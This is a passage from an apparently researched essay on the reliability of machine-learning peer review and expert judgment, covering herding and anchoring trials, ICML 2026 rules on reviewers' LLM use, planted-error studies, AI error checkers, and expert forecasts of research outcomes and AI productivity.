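Experiments on other groups had found that early proposals carry extra weight, so the first reviewer to speak in a committee's discussion might sway the rest. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this on 1,544 ICML papers that looked borderline and whose reviewers disagreed. For 755 papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join. For the other 789, they reversed the order.

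Reviewers didn't always comply, but the requests had a large effect on who spoke first. The opening reviewer's initial score averaged 4.03 out of 6 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. ICML accepted 21 per cent of papers in the first group and 25 per cent in the second, the opposite of what herding would produce. The difference of minus four percentage points has an interval from minus eight to plus one, so any advantage from a positive opening is probably very small. The average change in scores differed between the groups by no more than about 0.04 points.

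Discussion still narrowed the spread of scores for each paper, by about the same amount whoever started it. Reviewers converged towards the average of their initial scores. Their agreement may not extend to other committees, as the 2014 scores also suggested. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a medical study in which pairs of reviewers agreed more after discussing a case, but agreement between different pairs did not improve.

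The herding trial tested one kind of social influence, the order of speaking. ICML reviewers could already read each other's reviews and scores when the discussion began, and those scores may influence them more than the first comment does. *Prior and Prejudice* describes an experiment in which faculty at American medical schools reviewed a grant application and saw invented scores, supposedly from its other reviewers. Of the faculty, 47 per cent changed their own score, and all but one of those moved it towards the invented scores.

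Reviewers might also stick to their own first opinion. At NeurIPS 2016, fewer than one review in ten changed its score after the authors replied. Either stubborn reviewers or unconvincing replies could explain this. To separate the two, *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) used a reply that nobody could reasonably reject. The team wrote a fake paper about a tool for online shops and recruited 108 computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, to review it in individual video calls.

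The paper presented its main result in an animated chart. Half of the participants saw the full animation, and the other half saw only its first frame. The first frame showed the tool improving a rating by 0.02 points, while the full animation showed an improvement of about 0.4. After the second group had submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise their scores.

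| Average score | Frozen chart, first score | Frozen chart, revised score | Working chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The participants closed the whole gap on the "Evaluation" score, which measures how well the evidence supports the paper's conclusions, and about three quarters of the gap on the overall score. Neither revised score differed significantly from the score of the group that had seen the working chart.

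This null result is much weaker than the one on herding. Liu and colleagues report the probability that a random score from the working-chart group beats a random revised score, with ties split, so 50 per cent means no anchoring. For the overall score, the estimate is 50 per cent, with an interval from 40 to 61. But the probability was only 59 per cent before the revisions, so the interval includes the result one would expect if the participants had not adjusted at all. For the evaluation score, the initial figure was 64 per cent and the interval after revision runs from 38 to 59, which excludes complete anchoring but not partial anchoring. The participants could also blame the software for their first score, so revising it may have been easier for them than for a reviewer who has to admit that she misread a proof.

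### Rules on AI use at ICML 2026

Reviewers' use of language models can make it unclear whose judgment a review contains. ICML 2026 had two rules about this. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomised part of the assignment while respecting authors' and reviewers' requests.

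The researchers randomly chose 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, and moved them to the rule banning reviewers from using AI. ICML accepted 27.0 per cent of these papers and 26.5 per cent of the rest. The average scores were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 for the rest, out of 6. The researchers also assigned some reviewers to a rule at random, and 940 papers had at least one of these reviewers under each rule. On those papers, reviewers who could use AI gave scores 0.002 points higher, with an interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

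Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer. In the comparison between papers, area chairs rated them slightly better, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but about half of that advantage disappeared after Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. They found no difference in rated quality in the comparison between randomised reviewers. In a later abstract of their own trial, Goldberg and colleagues warn that length bias can distort studies of whether language models improve reviews.

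Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5 per cent of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive rule reported at least one forbidden use. The survey left out people the organisers had already caught. Kim and colleagues also ran 500 reviews from each randomised group through a detector of AI-generated text. It classified 48 per cent of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35 per cent under the permissive rule. Such detectors often classify human-written reviews as AI-written if a model has polished them, so these figures probably understate how many reviews people wrote themselves.

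The near-zero effects are therefore those of the rule, and AI use itself could have had larger ones. The detector found a difference of 13 percentage points between the groups in the share of reviews containing AI text. If the rule changed scores only by changing which reviews contained such text, dividing the interval for scores by 0.13 shows that the trial is consistent with AI text shifting a review's score by up to about half a point in either direction. The survey suggests a much wider gap in use, 22.5 against 91.5 per cent, which reduces the limit to about a tenth of a point. But many of the respondents had chosen their own rule, and some under the ban may have been reluctant to admit using AI.

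Equal average scores don't imply equally accurate reviews either. A model could lead reviewers to overlook one kind of mistake and catch another without changing the average. Checking whether a paper is technically correct is the part of reviewing closest to judging truth, and 41 per cent of respondents under the permissive rule had used a model for it, which the rule neither allowed nor forbade.

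Reviews written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, including those in both consistency experiments and the ICML 2020 studies, are fairly safe evidence about human judgment. More recent reviews reflect an unknown mix of human and model judgment, and selecting only reviews written under a ban on using models doesn't solve this problem. Researchers have better control when they watch participants work, as Liu and colleagues did on video.

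### Bias compared with disagreement

Disagreement between reviewers is larger than any of these biases, but averaging their scores reduces only the disagreement. If b is the bias and s is the standard deviation of different reviewers' scores for the same item, the average of n reviewers' scores has random error with variance s²/n. The bias is therefore larger than the standard deviation of the random error once n exceeds s²/b².

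| Feature | Scale | Bias (b) | Spread between judges (s) | Judges needed before bias is the larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label saying that NeurIPS rejected the paper | 10 points | 0.78 | 1.23 | 3 |
| Citation of the reviewer, at ICML | 6 points | 0.16 to 0.42 | 1.12 | 8 to about 50 |
| Useless padding in a review | 7 points | 0.56 | 1.05 | 4 |

The spreads are approximate. The first comes from Cortes and Lawrence's model of scores at NeurIPS 2014, where reviewers were more experienced than the novices in the resubmission trial. The second comes from the herding trial, for which Stelmakh and colleagues chose papers partly because their reviewers disagreed. The row on citations assumes that a paper cites all of its reviewers, which would be unusual. If it cites one in four, the bias in the average score falls to between 0.04 and 0.1 points. Citation bias could also add to the disagreement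 between committees, because one committee may include more of the researchers a paper cites than another does.

When a conference paper has the usual three or four reviewers, an irrelevant label could matter about as much as the luck of who reviews it. The 2014 consistency experiment allows a more direct comparison. Based on the variances in Cortes and Lawrence's model, the average score of three reviewers should have a variance of about 1.70. The two committees' averages correlated at 0.55, so 45 per cent of that variance, or 0.77, was specific to one committee. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.88 points. The rejection label caused a bias of 0.78 points, which is nearly as large, although its interval is wide.

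The WSDM result is similar in size. Tomkins and colleagues estimate that the effects of prestige were equivalent to 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations of the blind reviewers' quality score. A correlation of 0.38 between two reviewers implies that the random error in their average score has a standard deviation of about 0.67 on the same scale. If the test overstated the effects of prestige, this comparison does too.

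### Merit or truth

Most of these trials measured overall scores or decisions, so they mainly concern merit. A reviewer who favors a famous author's paper may expect more people to read it, without believing anything false. Scores for particular criteria are more informative. In the resubmission trial, seeing the label lowered the quality score most, by 0.46 points out of five (interval 0.23 to 0.69). The researchers had adapted their form from NeurIPS, where quality includes whether the evidence supports the claims, and the label had no connection with the evidence.

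Clarity scores fell almost as much, by 0.44 points, which suggests that the label lowered reviewers' general opinion of a paper and that this opinion influenced each specific score. Padding had a similar effect on ratings of reviews. Raters scored longer reviews 0.31 points higher on a five-point scale for how well they supported their assessments, although the extra text added no support.

An experiment in medicine came closer to measuring judgments of truth. Emerson and colleagues (2010) wrote a fictitious manuscript in two versions, one with a positive outcome and one with a negative one, and sent them to reviewers for orthopaedic journals. Of the reviewers who received the positive version, 97.3 per cent recommended acceptance, compared with 80.0 per cent for the negative version. That difference could partly reflect merit, since a positive result may reasonably count as more newsworthy.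 But reviewers also found about twice as many errors in the negative version, so a positive result seems to have made them worse at noticing mistakes.

A reviewer's prior beliefs can have a similar effect. In a 1977 psychology experiment, Michael Mahoney gave reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. According to a summary by Stelmakh and colleagues, reviewers judged the manuscript significantly more harshly when its results contradicted their theoretical views. Such preferences partly offset each other when a field is evenly divided between two theories, but not when nearly everyone holds the same one.

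Neither the ICML trials nor the NeurIPS padding trial repeated Emerson's experiment or Mahoney's. The first stage of the anchoring trial resembles them in that participants who saw the weaker chart gave lower scores, but they had good reason to, because the chart was the paper's main evidence that its tool worked. A machine learning version of Emerson's experiment would put the same mistakes into two copies of a paper, one in which the new method beats its baseline and one in which it doesn't, and count how many mistakes reviewers find in each.

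## Papers with known errors: what reviewers miss

Between 2022 and 2024, Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, planted serious errors in papers to test whether reviewers at a leading AI conference would notice them. The slides for NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), an evening session at which he spoke, outline the design. Shah's team wrote a paper and made three variants of it, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. All the errors were in the main text, so reviewers could find them without reading the appendices. The team worked with the conference's programme chairs and obtained 79 reviews through the conference's review process.

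*Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025), a Johns Hopkins student newspaper article about a talk by Shah, reports the results. Of the 79 reviewers, 54 (68 per cent) did not comment on the part containing the error, and 19 (24 per cent) thought that part was sound. Only one questioned it, saying it looked "really fishy".

These counts add up to 74, which leaves five of the 79 reviews unexplained. The newspaper also describes three different papers, while the slides describe three variants of one paper, and it ties the counts to the most blatant of the three errors. The reported figure of one in 79 could therefore be slightly off. If all five unexplained reviewers had also questioned the error, the detection rate would still be only six in 79, or 8 per cent.

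A bigger problem is that the experiment used only one paper, and the NeurIPS slides list generalisability as an important limitation. The 79 reviews give a fairly precise estimate of how often this conference's reviewers caught these errors, but the rate might have been different for a paper with more interesting proofs or with a mistake where reviewers usually look.

Medical journals had run similar tests with many more planted errors, and their reviewers did better. In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious manuscript to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal, who found about a third of its ten major errors. Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported the same year that *BMJ* reviewers commented on, on average, two of the eight weaknesses in a doctored paper. Sara Schroter and colleagues, in papers from 2004 and 2008 on a trial of reviewer training, found that *BMJ* reviewers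 caught between 2.6 and 3.0 of nine major errors per paper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) puts the detection rate in these trials at between a quarter and a third, and adds that training helped little.

### From one reviewer to four

Finding an error is different from voting on a claim, because one reviewer who spots it can show it to the others. If each reviewer independently finds the error with probability d, at least one of n reviewers finds it with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

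| Detection rate per reviewer | Chance that at least one of four finds it | Reviewers needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 79 | 5% | 55 |
| 6 in 79 | 27% | 9 |
| 30% | 76% | 2 |

An ordinary conference committee would catch most major errors if its reviewers detected them at the medical rate. At the rate in Shah's experiment, it would almost always miss them, and no conference could recruit enough reviewers to change that.

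Even the 76 per cent is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers' misses are independent. Suppose each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of finding any given error in one half of all errors, and nobody ever finds the other half. The average detection rate is still 30 per cent, but four reviewers together now find only 49 per cent of the errors, and no number of reviewers can find more than half. Real errors do differ in how often reviewers find them. In Schroter's trial, reviewers caught biased randomisation far more often than the other planted mistakes.

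The formula also applies only if someone acts on an objection that just one reviewer raises. With four reviewers and a detection rate of 30 per cent, exactly one of them finds the error 41 per cent of the time. Area chairs at NeurIPS 2021 rarely mentioned issues that only one reviewer had raised, although many of those issues were presumably minor. If the committee acted only when at least three of its four members had found the error, it would act 8 per cent of the time. Adding reviewers makes a majority rule even worse here, since Condorcet's theorem implies that a larger majority vote is less likely to be right when each judge is right less than half the time.

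### Why careless misses are systematic

Reviewers who skip a flawed proof think better of the paper than they should. Whether a reviewer skips the proof can depend on chance, such as how many other papers she has to read that day, but skipping it can't make the proof look worse than it is. These errors therefore all go in the same direction and don't cancel out.

Suppose a flaw should lower a paper's score by three points. Reviewers who find it score the paper correctly, apart from their other errors, and those who miss it score the paper three points too high. If 30 per cent of reviewers find the flaw, the average score is 2.1 points too high. Differences in who notices the flaw also add scatter, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for one reviewer and 0.7 for the average of four. Averaging therefore halves the scatter but does not reduce the 2.1-point bias. If only one reviewer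 in 79 finds the flaw, the bias is nearly the full three points and there is hardly any scatter, so the reviewers will also seem to agree.

Reviewers also misread correct papers and report flaws in them. Across all submissions, these false alarms might offset the missed errors, so the misses alone don't show that reviewers are too generous overall. But a false alarm about one paper doesn't help anyone detect a false theorem in another. The bias is also hard to correct. Even if a conference knew that its reviewers missed most errors, it wouldn't know which papers were flawed. It could subtract a point from every score, but that wouldn't change the ranking.

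Reviewers may also read welcome results less critically, as those in the orthopaedic trial by Emerson and colleagues seem to have done. If so, a false claim is most likely to survive review when the field would like it to be true.

### Mistakes in published papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) searched 2,500 published papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR for errors that remained after peer review. They used the language model GPT-5 first to list objective mistakes in each paper, such as invalid derivations, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables, and then, in a second pass, to recheck the list and remove false alarms. The second pass also marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change some of a paper's results, alter how readers interpret them or cause serious confusion. They told the model to ignore novelty, writing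 quality and the choice of experiments.

| Venue | Papers | Flagged mistakes per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018 to 2025 | 1,600 | 4.5 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS, 2021 to 2025 | 500 | 4.7 | 30.8% |
| TMLR, 2022 to 2025 | 400 | 5.3 | 36.0% |

The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in all but 19 of the 2,500 papers. Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83 per cent. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own published papers, and the checker found 60 per cent of them. If both rates held for the whole sample, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes, of which the checker correctly flagged about 3.9. These estimates are rough because the 60 papers all had at least one potentially substantive flag, and the planted errors may have been easier or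 harder to find than real ones.

Most of the mistakes were minor. For example, one robotics paper gives the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. But some invalidated a main result. A proof in a paper on optimal control uses the ratio of the probability densities of two ways of choosing actions. The second spreads its choices evenly over a continuous range, but the first always picks a single definite action and so has no density, which means the ratio does not exist. According to Bianchi and colleagues, three of the paper's four main theoretical results fail because of this error.

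The share of papers with a substantive mistake is less certain than the total number of mistakes. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker called 76 substantive and the human experts called 86, but only 62 were in both groups. This agreement is fairly good (a kappa of about 0.66), but people could still dispute whether a particular paper has a substantive mistake. The experts also disagreed among themselves about what counted as substantive.

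*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019) reports an older, smaller check made without a language model. They looked for simple arithmetical and statistical errors in 49 papers that used machine learning to predict software defects, and found demonstrable errors in 22.

The audit by Bianchi and colleagues shows that peer review lets many checkable mistakes through. It cannot show what fraction of mistakes reviewers catch, because the ones they caught were removed before publication or led to rejection. Reviewers also did not necessarily overlook every mistake that remains. Some may have noticed a wrong cross-reference without mentioning it, authors may have introduced mistakes when revising, and many mistakes are in appendices that reviewers were not required to read. The number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in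 2025, and the increase persisted when the checker was run on only the first ten pages, but it is unclear whether reviewers or authors became less careful.

The audit also provides little evidence about whether the mistakes reviewers missed tend to favor a paper's claims. A mislabelled figure doesn't favor the paper's method, and Bianchi and colleagues did not count how many mistakes made a paper's claims look stronger than they were. Their definition of an objective mistake excludes experimental design, so the audit could have flagged nothing in a paper that compared its method with a badly tuned baseline.

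### Failing to look and being fooled

Reviewers can miss an error because they never checked the flawed claim or because they checked it and believed it. Asking them to check one specific passage, as a leaf judgment does, might catch errors they would otherwise have overlooked. Reviewers who checked a false claim and believed it would still miss the error however much time they had.

Shah's experiment only partly separates these explanations. The 54 silent reviewers may have skimmed the flawed part, or read it closely and found nothing to say. The 19 who thought it was sound seem more likely to have been fooled, but a reviewer can praise a paper's key contribution after reading little more than the abstract. According to Makkuni, Shah largely attributed the result to pressure and lack of time.

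GPT-4's performance on the same errors supports that explanation for at least one of them. It caught the most obvious error in every run, found another only sometimes, after a prompt directed it to the relevant section, and never found the third. Shah (2025) calls its performance comparable to that of the 79 reviewers, presumably meaning all of them together. If a 2023 model could reliably spot the most obvious error from the paper's text, experts who read that passage carefully should have been able to as well. The third error may have been hard enough for an attentive reader to miss.

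Fabricated references are a clearer example of errors that reviewers miss because they don't check. Fortune (2026) reported that a company had found fabricated citations in papers accepted and presented at NeurIPS. A reviewer who searched for a nonexistent paper would discover the problem within a minute, even if they held mistaken beliefs about machine learning. But reviewers have little reason to look up every reference, so missing fabricated ones doesn't show that they read proofs just as carelessly.

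The best evidence that experts can recognise errors they would normally miss comes from the 263 confirmed mistakes in the audit. Each had survived peer review, as well as the authors' own proofreading. Once the checker pointed to a particular line and gave a reason, an expert could usually tell that the line was wrong. Some of these mistakes are simple enough for anyone to verify. One paper claims that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀMx is never negative for the product M. Take

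A = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and B = [[1, 1], [1, 1]].

Both are positive semidefinite, but for their product, xᵀABx equals x₁² + x₁x₂, which is −1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2.

Another paper has a theorem stating that a certain neural network always gives different codes to different graphs, provided that its component functions never map different inputs to the same output. The code is computed from the values of the graph's end nodes at every layer, pooled without recording which layer each value came from. One of the experts found a counterexample. One graph has two unconnected nodes with the values 0 and 2, another has two with the values 1 and 3, and the network's single layer swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The first graph produces 0 and 2 followed by 1 and 3, while the second produces 1 and 3 followed by 0 and 2. The pooled values are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in both cases, so the two graphs get the same code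 and the theorem is false. The faulty proof was in an appendix, so reviewers may not have read it.

The confirmation rate calls for some caution. The experts who checked the flags were the study's authors, who had an interest in their checker being right. They rejected 53 of the 316 flags, but outsiders might have rejected more. The task was also easier than a leaf judgment, because they had already read the checker's account of what was supposedly wrong. Someone who agrees that a step is invalid after reading an explanation might have accepted the same step if simply asked whether it was correct. A better test would pay experts to check a mixture of flawed and sound passages, with no hint about which were which. In debate, an opponent has a reason to point out the flaw, but it may object just as confidently to a correct step.

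Some of the mistakes look more like false beliefs than slips. The matrix paper presented its claim as following directly from the definition, and a reviewer who remembered the same wrong rule would have approved it even after reading every word. The density ratio in the control paper resembles a standard technique that works when both distributions have densities, so a reader who had used that technique many times could easily accept it. Adding reviewers with the same training would help less with these mistakes than with errors caused by haste.

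Inattention probably explains more of the misses than false belief does, at least for local mistakes that an expert can check from the paper alone. That is encouraging for methods that direct people's attention to one small question. But Bianchi and colleagues chose to look for objective mistakes because these have clear answers, which makes the audit's sample favorable to this conclusion. The audit would have missed any error that both the checker and the experts judged correct, and a model trained on the field's papers may well reproduce some of the field's mistaken beliefs.

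### How well AI checkers do

AI systems now find most planted errors in machine learning papers when they have detailed instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 180 errors in copies of 15 recent preprints, ranging from slightly misquoted figures to an abstract that contradicted the paper. They asked three language models to review the copies, using two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of instructions on what to check. Newer models have since surpassed the three they tested.

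| Model | Errors found with one sentence | Errors found with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Skepthical, a system built by the same team, combines several models with calculation tools and reads the cited papers. It found 76.7 per cent of the errors, not significantly different from the best single model's rate. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 91 per cent of the mathematical errors but only 58 per cent of the misrepresented citations.

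The models seem to have missed many errors because they weren't told to look for them, since their knowledge was the same under both prompts. Gemini found more than four times as many errors when told what to check. *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023) had already found that GPT-4 did better when asked a specific question, such as where the errors were, than when asked to write a review. The same may be true of people. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that human reviewers judge each criterion less well when they have to judge several at once. An ordinary review covers novelty, clarity and importance as well as correctness, so it probably understates how well the reviewer could check a proof.

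These detection rates depend heavily on the kind of error. Xi and colleagues used language models to plant 713 errors in papers accepted at ICML 2025, each designed to invalidate one of the paper's claims, and removed trivial ones. GPT-5, the best of the five models then tested, located the faulty passage within three guesses 19 per cent of the time and within ten guesses 39 per cent of the time. These errors resemble the ones in Shah's experiment more than a misquoted figure does. The two benchmarks tested different generations of models and scored them differently, so the gap between 39 and 81 per cent doesn't measure progress.

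False alarms limit what a checker can do without human help. On clean copies of the machine learning papers, Zubeldia and colleagues judged 9 of the 69 flags from GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions to be clearly false. But across the leading systems, 67 per cent of mathematical flags were false. An expert would have to sort the real mathematical errors from the rest, working from a model's explanation of each supposed error. Other language models did most of the scoring in this study, and humans checked detections on only one paper, so these rates are also approximate.

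Combining checkers helps, because they miss different things. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and all the systems together found 93, though Litvak did not measure false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. Failing to tune a baseline can leave the same kind of gap in a machine learning paper. Every sentence and number may be correct, and a reviewer will notice the problem only if she thinks to ask about a missing experiment.

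## Expert predictions checked against results

An expert who overlooks a missing experiment can still predict its result, and running the experiment shows whether she was right. Wrong predictions also have a direction, so one can count how many err in the same direction.

The number of results matters more than the number of experts for detecting systematic error. If a hundred experts predict the outcome of one experiment and nearly all guess too high, they share an error. But one result cannot show whether experts usually guess too high on such questions or this experiment happened to surprise them.

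### Choosing the better of two methods

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took 45 pairs of methods from published papers and removed the results from the descriptions. They then asked 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of machine learning that deals with text, to predict which method in a pair would score higher. The correct answer was the method that had won on more of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, taking nine minutes on average.

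The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, while random guessing would average 50 per cent. The best researcher on each of the five topics reached 60.0 per cent. Wen and colleagues also trained an AI system on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers, and it reached 64.4 per cent.

With only 45 pairs, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, running from 35 to 63 per cent for the majority vote and from 50 to 77 per cent for the system. If the two err independently, the interval for the system's lead of 16 percentage points runs from about −5 to 36, so the lead could be due to chance. The 60.0 per cent is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because Wen and colleagues picked the best researchers after seeing the scores. If five people each guessed nine pairs by tossing a coin, the highest scorer would get 69 per cent right on average.

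The experts' vote could have been at chance level because the descriptions were uninformative, or because the experts relied on shared cues that were wrong as often as they were right. Their agreement favors the second explanation. Each researcher matched their group's majority 75.1 per cent of the time. Five people tossing coins would do so 69 per cent of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The researchers' rate is about 3.5 standard errors higher, which implies that two researchers chose the same method on 55 to 63 per cent of pairs, a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.25.

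So the researchers agreed on something, but it didn't help them predict the results. The descriptions contained useful information, since the trained system was right on 77 per cent of the full set of 1,585 pairs. A larger panel relying on the same cues would probably have done no better.

Wen and colleagues suggest that mathematical complexity is one misleading cue. Researchers often preferred the more mathematically complex method in pairs where it lost. This isn't enough to establish a bias, because anyone who gives complexity some weight will do badly on pairs chosen because the more complex method lost. Testing for a bias would also require pairs where the more complex method won, to see whether researchers lose more accuracy on the first group than they gain on the second.

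The experts might also do better on other pairs. Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs a challenging subset, and their own system did worse on them than on the full set. The answers came from the papers' own tables, which may inflate the gains of the method each paper proposed.

Chance-level predictions would do less harm if experts knew which ones to distrust, as experts in the natural sciences seem to. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts to predict the results of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, using a mix of multiple-choice, numerical and free-form questions. The experts were right about 20 per cent of the time, but their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80 per cent on those they rated most predictable. The accuracy of language models stayed near 20 per cent however predictable they rated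 the outcome. The NLP researchers gave a prediction and a reason but no such rating, so it is unclear whether machine learning experts can also tell which of their predictions to distrust.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Expert reviewers in another pair of studies overrated research ideas generated by AI. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto collected proposals for new ways of prompting language models, some from NLP researchers and some from an AI agent. Reviewers who did not know the source rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel and scored them higher on average for excitement and expected effectiveness.

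In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each carry out a different one of these ideas. They randomly assigned each researcher a human or an AI idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

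| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

Scores can fall even if the first ratings were unbiased, because reviewers may hold a finished paper to a higher standard than a proposal, or the second panel may have been stricter. But these differences should affect human and AI ideas alike, so subtracting one fall from the other removes their effect. The effectiveness score, which is closest to a judgment of truth, fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ideas.

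The 1.83-point difference is an average over dozens of ideas, each with several reviews, so random errors in individual ratings should mostly have cancelled. Si and colleagues also did not choose the ideas for their high first scores; selecting them that way would have made a fall likely by chance alone. The remaining error is systematic, since reviewers in general made it about AI ideas. Individual reviewers' effectiveness scores had a standard deviation of about two points, so this bias is large enough to exceed the random error in an average of only two reviews.

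The researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea, so they might have put less effort into the AI ideas. But reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and their projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. Six AI ideas also called for studies with human participants or annotators, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these proposals had received high excitement scores largely because of its planned study. Si and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they excluded all six ideas.

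The reviewers' comments suggest that in their first ratings they often assumed a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. One warned that a paper's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Once they had results, they noticed missing baselines, heavy computing requirements and poor generality, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals. These are mostly omissions, like the planted errors that every AI checker missed in Litvak's test.

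Human ideas scored higher than AI ideas on all four measures after the experiments, but with only 43 ideas that lead could be chance, so the study doesn't show that human ideas are better. The AI agent also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that newer ones have far surpassed. The result is better evidence about reviewers than about the ideas AI systems produce today.

### Predicting how much AI tools help

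*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 trial in which nearly everyone predicted the wrong sign for the effect of AI tools on completion time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The effect is the average completion time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one, so a negative number means that AI saves time.

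| Judgment or measurement | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

The machine learning experts expected tasks to take 62 per cent as long with AI as without it, but the tasks took 119 per cent as long. Their error more plausibly came from shared evidence than from carelessness, because they had detailed information about the trial and could earn money for accuracy. Earlier experiments had found time savings of 21 and 56 per cent, but on artificial tasks that needed little knowledge of an existing project. Experts who relied on those experiments would all have overestimated the time saved.

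The developers' forecasts were informative even though they predicted a speedup and AI slowed them down. The times they predicted for tasks with AI correlated with the actual times at 0.64. AI slowed them down less on tasks where they expected more help from it, and not at all on the third of tasks where they expected the most. They could therefore tell where AI would be more useful, but they overestimated its usefulness overall, an error that someone who knew about it could have corrected by adding a constant to their forecasts.

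After finishing the tasks, the developers had barely changed their minds and believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for saving time.

All 88 outside experts were predicting the result of one trial, so their shared error does not show that experts generally overrate AI tools. The developers knew their projects unusually well, and Becker and colleagues found evidence that this contributed to the slowdown. The researchers note that AI could still save time in smaller or less familiar projects.

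In a follow-up, METR (2026) tested newer tools from August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval −38 to +9 per cent), and 47 new developers took 4 per cent less (−15 to +9). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time AI saves. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

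The follow-up doesn't make the 2025 forecasts any more accurate, because they were about older tools. But it shows how quickly a correction can go out of date. Adding 57 percentage points to the machine learning experts' forecast would have matched the first trial's result exactly, but would probably have been badly wrong a year later.

People can also adjust for a bias once they know about it. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured. Nobody measured the true gains, so the staff may have overcorrected.

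### Forecasts of AI progress

Experts have more often underestimated than overestimated how fast AI as a whole would improve. In a 2022 tournament, domain experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests) predicted future AI achievements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities both groups had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

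| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

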